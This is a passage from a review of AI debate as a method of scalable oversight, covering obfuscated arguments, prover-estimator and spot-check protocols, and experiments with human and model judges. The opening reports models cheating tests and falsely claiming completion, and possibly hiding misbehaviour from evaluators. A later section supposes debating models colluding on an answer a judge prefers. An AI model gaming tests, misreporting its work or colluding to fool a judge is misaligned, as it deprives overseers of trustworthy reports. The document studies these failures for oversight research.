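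Rates of bad behaviour are harder to interpret. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that on coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. Those were leading models in the spring of 2026, and researchers could catch them because they knew the tasks were impossible. A lower rate in a later model might mean that it behaves better or that it hides its bad behaviour better. Hubinger saw early signs of such hiding in 2025, when models were getting better at recognising tests. At that time, misbehaving models still tended to write out their bad reasoning where people could read it. People would lose one of their easiest checks if models stopped doing this but kept misbehaving.

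Persuasion also needs watching, because every method that rewards human approval also rewards persuasiveness to some degree. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

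The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human reply speed and message length. This gives some support to debate's strict limits on what each side may say. The experiments also set AI against people, not against an equally persuasive model as in debate. A more worrying finding for debate would be that greater persuasive skill helps the side with the false answer more than the side with the true one.

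## Whether a judge can check an argument too long to read

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues built on debate needs a solution to obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments with so many plausible steps that even their author can't find the faulty one. The judge could follow any single step but could never read them all. Much of the theoretical work on debate since 2020 has tried to close this computation gap.

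### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe trials in which people acted as both debaters and judges. Debaters who knew more physics than the judge argued for different answers to problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track or a ball on a string. The judges were online workers, and many of the early ones were careless. The researchers wanted judges who could think clearly but could not solve the problem alone, so they then accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

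Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others used a word in one sense early on and in another later. To counter this, the opponent of an AI debater could question a copy of it saved earlier in the debate, which had no access to the later arguments. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

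None of these rules stopped obfuscation. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a dam will hold. She looks for a related statement that could easily be true or false, such as that the dam stands on granite, and makes two claims:

- The dam stands on granite.
- If the dam stands on granite, it will hold.

Alice claims that the rock under the dam is granite, and that if it is granite, the dam will hold. Bob, the honest debater, has a quick and reliable way to work out that the dam will fail, but he does not know what the rock is. If it is granite, Alice's second claim is false. If it is anything else, her first claim is false and her second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition fails. Exactly one of the claims is therefore false, but neither debater knows which.

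Alice can split both claims in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. The number of claims doubles with each round and reaches 1,024 after ten, but still only one of them is false.

### One false step in a thousand

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Checking 100 steps raises that chance to 10 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 950 checks. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is as likely to be sound as obfuscated, then checks 100 steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

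Bob can't do much to help. He can honestly say that one step is wrong and that any given step is 99.9 per cent likely to be right. If the rules let him choose which half of the argument to examine, he has to guess correctly about ten times in a row to reach the wrong step.

Honest arguments can be long too, so the judge can't distrust an argument just for its length. One honest argument in the trials had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest debater can also attack a sound argument by insisting that it contains a mistake he can't locate.

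A simpler example comes from arithmetic. A fast test shows that RSA-2048, a particular number with 617 digits, is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some chosen number and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements must be false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number, which is much harder than testing whether it is prime. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to reject this trick, since the difference in difficulty is well known. They could not find a similar way to recognise the trick in the physics arguments.

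The evidence from the trials is suggestive but informal. Barnes and Christiano published examples but no success rate, and they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether anyone could find the flaws. Barnes also suspected that people might be worse at this tactic than AI models would be.

The problem affects amplification because a person may split a question into parts that the copies of the model cannot answer reliably. Someone trying to work out whether the dam will hold might ask a copy about the rock, get a guess, and base the rest of the answer on it. Barnes pointed out that the resulting tree of questions and answers can look just like one in which the question was split well and the answer is right. A person may have to go through the whole tree to tell them apart.

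Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument too long to read only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is still fairly small or because it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion. They believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### Doubly-efficient debate

If Alice must write out every step in terms a person could judge, she cannot hide an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built doubly-efficient debate on this idea. Their example is a model that drafts a long contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but no developer could pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. In their protocol, Alice writes out the full argument that the contract is correct, and Bob picks one step for the judge to check, as in cross-examination.

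Bob can find the fault because each step is a question a person could answer, and both models have learned to predict what people would answer. If a tireless person could settle the matter in T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge must answer does not grow with T. This result improves on the 2018 theory, which assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power.

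The theory treats human judgement as an oracle that should be consulted sparingly. Only the judge's real answers count as consultations, so the debaters can use their own predictions of those answers as often as they like. After training, the two models still debate each answer, but no person takes part. Developers accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

People often disagree, so the researchers also analysed an oracle that answers with some randomness. In the review of caffeine studies, Alice might predict that three-quarters of experts would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the researchers ask many experts and check whether about three-quarters of them find one.

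The number of experts stays fixed as the review gets longer, but it can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, and a final answer that shifts no more than the experts' opinions do, the judge would need about 20 million answers to that one question. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the figure probably reflects the method of proof more than any real need. The number of answers needed also rises with the square of the final answer's sensitivity to the experts' opinions.

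Doubly-efficient debate does not cover problems whose full argument is too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model might have learned a shortcut from its training data, and that a human-readable justification of the shortcut could be as long as the data. If a human-readable argument needs the square of the number of steps the model takes, a million-step computation would take a trillion steps to explain. The theorems for doubly-efficient debate also assume that both debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question that comes up.

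Alice can shorten the argument by writing it in large steps and expanding only the one that Bob disputes. If an argument has 1,000 large steps, each made of 1,000 small ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob then has to know which large step is wrong before he sees the small steps inside it, so obfuscation becomes possible again.

One suggested remedy is for Bob to give Alice problems of the same kind with answers he has planted. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to find them. If she failed, that would show she could not know where a number's factors lie. The post describes cases where this works and cases where it does not.

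### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. Instead of finding the flaw, he only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They released the protocol in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
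2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, or accepts it as about right. She also splits the claim into a few parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program works out what these new estimates imply about the whole claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. If the two differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses in proportion.
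5. Alice chooses one part, which becomes the new claim, and bets on Bob's estimate for it. The debate continues from there.
6. Once a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and that judgement settles the last bet.

Alice also earns a small opening reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

The argument with 1,000 steps shows why obfuscation no longer helps. Bob says the conclusion is false, exactly one step is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. So he gives each step a 99.9 per cent probability of being true. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice can bet only on the difference between an estimate and a person's judgement of that step. Suppose she picks a step at random and bets that Bob's estimate is too high. The step is true 999 times in 1,000, and she loses 0.001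 each time. Once in 1,000 it is false, and she gains 0.999. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she always bets that the estimate is too low.

Alice can gain only by finding the false step more often than chance, which she can't do in an obfuscated argument. If she knew where it was, Bob should know too, because the debaters are copies, or near copies, of the same model. Irving stressed in a later discussion that the guarantee fails if Alice is the stronger model.

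A real debate would split the claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof's limit on Bob's extra work includes the factor q × 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts. That factor is 128 for two parts and more than 10 billion for ten.

The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob of modest size can give estimates that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the true answers. It constructs this Bob by finding bets that Alice would win and correcting his estimates until no such bets remain. Nobody could do this in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. So the theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not whether ordinary training would find him.

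### Why stability matters for usefulness but not for safety

Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob is lying. Her claim rests on 100 parts, all true and all necessary. Bob says that the claim is false because exactly one part is wrong, and that it could be any of them. His estimate for the whole claim is completely wrong, but he gives each part a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low. Alice knows that every part is true, but she gains only 0.01 by betting that his estimate for a part is too low.

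An honest Bob would give the same estimates if Alice's argument were obfuscated, so the rules that protect him from a liar also let Bob reject a true argument of this form.

The researchers deal with this by requiring arguments to be stable, which limits how much errors in the parts can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For an argument in which all 100 parts must be true, ρ is 100. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to be wrong. This happens when exactly one part is always wrong and each of the 100 is equally likely to be that part.

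An argument from many studies can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in the drug's favour, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 4 per cent.

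If an argument is stable, Bob can't be badly wrong about the whole while being almost right about every part. An honest Alice can trace his error to a part of the argument, then to a part of that part, until he changes his estimate or a person judges the final claim. The rewards grow each round, so what she wins at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose, and people may fail to learn something true. A dishonest Alice still gains nothing, so the researchers say they need stability only for usefulness, not for safety. Developers could also see when training had failed, because Alice's average reward would fall below a known level. But the guarantee is an average over many questions, so it allows a small share of wrong answers.

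The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as co-authors. The corrected definition limits changes in each part's overall probability, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on the other parts.

Nobody knows how often real questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The judge would then need to recognise whether the evidence was independent, which is difficult in AI safety research, where ten papers may all depend on one doubtful theory. Mathematical proofs have a different problem, since one bad step can ruin them. The revised paper suggests having a computer check the mathematical claims and using debate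 for the rest.

### Barnes's reply

Beth Barnes, who ran the 2020 trials with Christiano, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But Barnes did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and found the paper's title a bit misleading. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples from the trials. The stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that depends on every step.

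Irving agreed. He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to run more trials with people and build better sets of test questions. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked Barnes to explain her view. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments threatened only the honest side's ability to win, and that the result should matter a good deal to them.

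Barnes and Pfau can both be right. The proof gives good reason to worry less that debate would train models to win with obfuscated lies, at least if training can produce a Bob like the one it describes. But it gives little reason to worry less that debate would leave many truths unrewarded.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscation rarely matters in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find a stable argument. The people in the 2020 trials might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol for determining when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would have found any flaw. Judges could then trust some long arguments that depend on every step.

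### Spot checks and their limit

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part. Bob doesn't have to know whether any part is false.

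Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and she needs only a majority. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding one of these with a random pick, and ten picks would find one about 95 per cent of the time. If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, a single miscounted paper could remove her majority, and a random pick might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can still win by pointing out how narrow the majority is.

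When an argument has several levels, the chance of reaching an error shrinks at each level. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 190 debates give him a 95 per cent chance of catching one. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything at the bottom level would mean judging 970,299 claims.

This guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training more stable.

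Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. For an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true, the sensitivity is 1,000, so finding the flaw reliably takes on the order of 1,000 checks. The judge who checks one random step therefore does about as well as this kind of protocol allows. The proof does not assume that Bob has any special ability to recognise a false step, and the researchers leave open whether a protocol could make better use of what he knows.

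Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, go further and remove Bob. They argue that debate makes two doubtful assumptions: that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In their protocols, a single model first commits to a record of the human answers its calculation uses. The judge then checks a random sample of these answers, and the model can't change the record after seeing which ones the judge picked.

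This works if a small share of wrong answers cannot change the result. For example, if more than 1 per cent of the answers must be wrong to change the result, 300 random checks would find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time when that many are wrong. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require this tolerance of anything based on human judgement, since people make mistakes, and suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority view. They cite an earlier proof that no single-model method works for every calculation, because the judge has to check every answer when every answer matters. An opponent may be unnecessary for arguments that tolerate a few wrong answers. However, Li and colleagues note that the single-model protocol needs the whole calculation set out at the start, while in a debate Alice can split her claims as it goes on.

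### A trial with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Both debaters began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

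Training updated Bob in every cycle to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and updated Alice every fifth cycle to increase her reward. Neither learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion run, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave everything a probability near 50 per cent.

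Guan and Hou found that their set-up broke several of the theory's assumptions. Bob's estimates were unreliable, Alice's arguments were inconsistent from one level to the next, neither side found a good response to the other, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training adjusts a network, and not just to the size of the models.

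The experiment only weakly supports that diagnosis. The models were very small by the standards of 2026, the debates had few levels, and the 8-billion-parameter model completed only 120 cycles in four days. The prover hardly changed in that time, so the experiment barely tested the rules. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they did not test obfuscation, because learning failed even without deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable and training Bob separately before the two models learn together. The experiment does show that a protocol backed by a proof can still give models too poor a signal to learn from.

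### When the judge lacks the concepts

All of these protocols end with a question that a person can answer. For the honest side to win, the theorems also require that Alice can answer every smaller question leading to it. A model that has noticed the transistor fault in the diamond vault may have no such series of questions. If the judge has to decide whether a pattern of current means that the camera's picture is fake, the theory assumes the judge's answer is correct.

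A missing concept can also make an argument much longer. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert who relies on experience, as the violin dealer does, may have to replace each idea with a long explanation to convince a layperson. The expert's intuition might not help find a mistake in that longer version, because it is structured so differently from the expert's own reasoning. A model could likewise know the answer but be unable to defend it against an obfuscated argument.

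Some knowledge may have no argument that a person could follow. Barnes gave this as a reason why even a protocol that recognised obfuscation would not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Barnes also said it was easy to find examples of knowledge with no argument that is both compact and stable, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations.

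*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers a partial answer. If an ordinary computer can simulate any physical process reasonably efficiently, people could in principle check whatever the model does as a series of small steps. But this would replace the missing concept with an enormous calculation in which one wrong step could change the result. Spot checks work badly here, and doubly-efficient debate would require Alice to write out the whole calculation. Even then, the judge would be confirming that each step followed the rules, and might never learn what the calculation was about.

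## How well weaker judges do when stronger debaters argue

Most experiments on debate involve no training. Researchers have people or existing AI models argue over questions with known answers, and count how often a judge picks the right answer. Debate training depends on the judge being accurate, because a judge who often favoured the wrong side would reward wrong answers. Accuracy in these experiments isn't enough, though, since training would give debaters much more practice at persuading the judge.

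### Debates over a hidden text

In the early trials, the debaters knew more than the judge because only they could read a long text. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried this with human debaters and judges, first with one round of argument and then with two. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates and more skilled debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. They chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent in consultancy, where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong in half the sessions. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in 100 (p = 0.04).

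Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were then right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less of the story and often repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 per cent when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

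In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, both human and AI, answer questions about a text hidden from the judges. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The next step was to test whether debate still helped when the questions did not depend on a hidden text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well weaker models judge debates between stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. In three of the sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

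When a text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest, although judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. When there was no hidden text, GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

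When the judge could not see the text, debaters could support a claim with a quotation, and software confirmed that the words were in the text. This made the judge's task easier in one respect than it is in a dispute over a calculation, where the debaters' advantage is mainly in computation and the judge has to follow the reasoning. Part of debate's early success therefore probably came from debaters finding the right passage, which is weak evidence about whether a judge can assess an argument.

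### What debate has to beat

Consultancy was meant to represent the worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which a model argues persuasively whether or not it is right. It is an easy baseline for debate to beat. If the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 50 per cent. A model that chose its own answers might be right on 80 per cent of the same questions, and a judge who always agreed with it would score 80 per cent.

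In open consultancy, a model chooses an answer and argues for it. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally likely to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, a second model argues against the first model's answer. Judges then rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

On the questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the debater's own choice was right about 84 times in 100. If the opponent persuades the judge to reject 5 per cent of those right answers, the judge loses about four correct verdicts. The judge must then reject four of the 16 wrong answers to be as accurate as if it had accepted every choice. Some loss of accuracy might be acceptable in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

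Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that tests of oversight should use open consultancy as the baseline. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method had beaten this baseline, and no method beat it in their own experiments either.

In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who used it were right 69 per cent of the time. Others also read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued once for each answer, and they scored 73 per cent. That was not significantly different from the model's own score, so they would have done about as well by accepting its answers.

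People had more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's advice on what to look up. People with the advice got 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 74 per cent for people without it and 75 per cent for GPT-4's own answers.

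On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

The freelancers lacked facts, but many also lacked the concepts needed to use what they found. A layperson can look up the rules on hearsay evidence and still not see how an exception applies. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that weak advice didn't help, but provides little evidence about whether strong advice would. It also did not include a debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov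 and colleagues, including Recchia, 2026) studies debate itself.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right, and those who sent none did best. This suggests that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

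That strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model is right 70 per cent of the time, both on those 40 and on the rest. If the person uses their own answers for the 40 and the model's for the other 60, they score 82. That beats the model's 70, even though the person caught none of its mistakes on the questions where they needed its help. The advantage disappears as the model learns the answers the person already knew.

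### People who start with the wrong belief

The judges in the hidden-text debates had no opinion about the story because they had never read it, but overseers will often have opinions, some of them wrong. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people to see whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs about ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and nuclear fusion.

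Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the person chose again. This information gap is harder for a judge to overcome than a hidden text because the debaters had no verified quotations. When one debater said that Concorde had flown paying passengers since 1976 and the other said that such aircraft had never worked reliably, the judge had to decide which claim was more believable.

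Of the 92 people who judged a debate about statements they had just considered, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Sixteen of them switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group.

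Debate does seem to have moved judges towards the truth. The debate group started at 41.3 per cent, below what guessing would give, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the technology. Their score would also have risen if debate had merely confused them into guessing, but they should then have abandoned right and wrong answers at similar rates. Instead, 35 per cent of those who were wrong switched, against 11 per cent of those who were right. With consultancy, 41 per cent of those who were wrong switched, against 44 per cent of those who were right.

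It is less clear how much better debate was than consultancy. The final scores were 57.6 per cent for debate and 48.8 per cent for consultancy, a gap of about nine points that chance alone could easily produce in groups of this size. The judges who began with a false belief about the technology improved from 20 to 44 per cent, but most were still wrong.

The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4 per cent on the second. But after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, the p-value for the second score against guessing was 1.0, and the plausible range for that score was 49 to 67 per cent. Carro and colleagues point out that the score was close to the 57.6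 per cent in the main experiment, but with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The experiment therefore leaves open whether what people learned carried over.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had earlier studied people with existing beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people tend to have stronger views. Carro and colleagues report that debate did better than consultancy in that study too, although human judges gained less than in the later one. Rahman's judges were also more accurate to begin with, so it is hard to tell whether firmer beliefs or less room for improvement explains the smaller gain.

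### Panels of judges

A panel might correct individual judges' mistakes. Carro and colleagues took people who had judged the same debate separately, afterwards put them into groups of three, and counted their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Most of this gain came from the debate, since the groups voted both before and after it. Voting can't add much when each judge is only slightly more accurate than chance. If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time.

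Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent while their confidence rose. Confidence after a debate still gave some indication of accuracy. Judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about 28 per cent of verdicts were given with that much confidence.

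The researchers also tried panels of AI models, instructing some to start from a true belief about the technology and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority often adopted the majority's view. Those instructed to hold the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while those instructed to hold the false belief switched to it only 17.7 per cent of the time. Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

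Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The mixed panels were also given invented personal details, such as a religion or a political party, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using different models and how much from those details. Still, the poor results for identical judges are what one would expect if copies make the same errors.

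### When the judge is another model

Carro and colleagues also tested eight models as judges of the same debates. When the judges weren't told what to believe, most could already answer most of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

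Instructing the models to hold a false belief did not make them behave like mistaken people. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent after it. It had been instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so it may have been following the first instruction. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether debate can correct a model's real mistakes.

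*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a clearer test because nothing is hidden from the judge and a program can check the answers. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which was a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could in principle have worked this out from what it saw, so the gap between the judge and the stronger model was a computation gap.

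The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80 per cent but its macro-F1 is 44 per cent, because it never identifies an incorrect one. The last column shows how many points debate added compared with open consultancy.

| Task | Debater and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with debate |
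|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in every pair, so this advantage does not by itself explain where debate helped. Debate helped when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could unaided. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and judge were about equally good at this.

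In those two pairs, the judges also checked solutions for themselves less often when they had a critic. The researchers read a sample of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution in 67 to 82 per cent of them without a critic, but in 16 to 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead. In the three pairs that improved, judges kept checking. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's habits and the general ability of the models.

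Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, judges who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as judges who also read the later exchanges. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one. This helps developers who want cheap labels, but it also means these trials barely test the theory of debate, which relies on later rounds to narrow the dispute.

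The format may also not count as debate, since the critic was free to agree with the proposer and nobody told it to defend a false claim. In the online discussion *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that scalable oversight needs tests in which one side tries to mislead. The researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial. Their result is better evidence about how judges use honest help than about how well they resist a skilled liar.

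### Letting the experts settle it

If a judge struggles to choose between two experts, the experts could try to settle the question themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the point their disagreement depended on. Each model could adopt the other's answer, and if they still disagreed after five turns, the judge chose.

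The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models had given different answers and one of them was right. Many were graduate-level science questions. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, knew less than the experts and reasoned less well, so the trial mixed all three gaps. The averages were:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with each expert keeping its first answer | 49.2% |
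| Two experts arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

The gain over debate is large, but the judge contributed little to it. The experts agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The better expert of each pair, working alone, was right 64.6 per cent of the time on average, so someone who knew which expert was better could have done slightly better by using only that expert's answers. But GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 together reached 67.6 per cent, above Kimi K2's 64.9 alone, while the other pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored well below Claude alone.

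Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally trying to find the truth, and letting them confer makes sense under that assumption. But it gives no protection if both experts know the answer and expect the judge to prefer a different one, as in the vault example. They could agree on the answer they expect the judge to prefer, and a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would accept it.

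### As the gap widens

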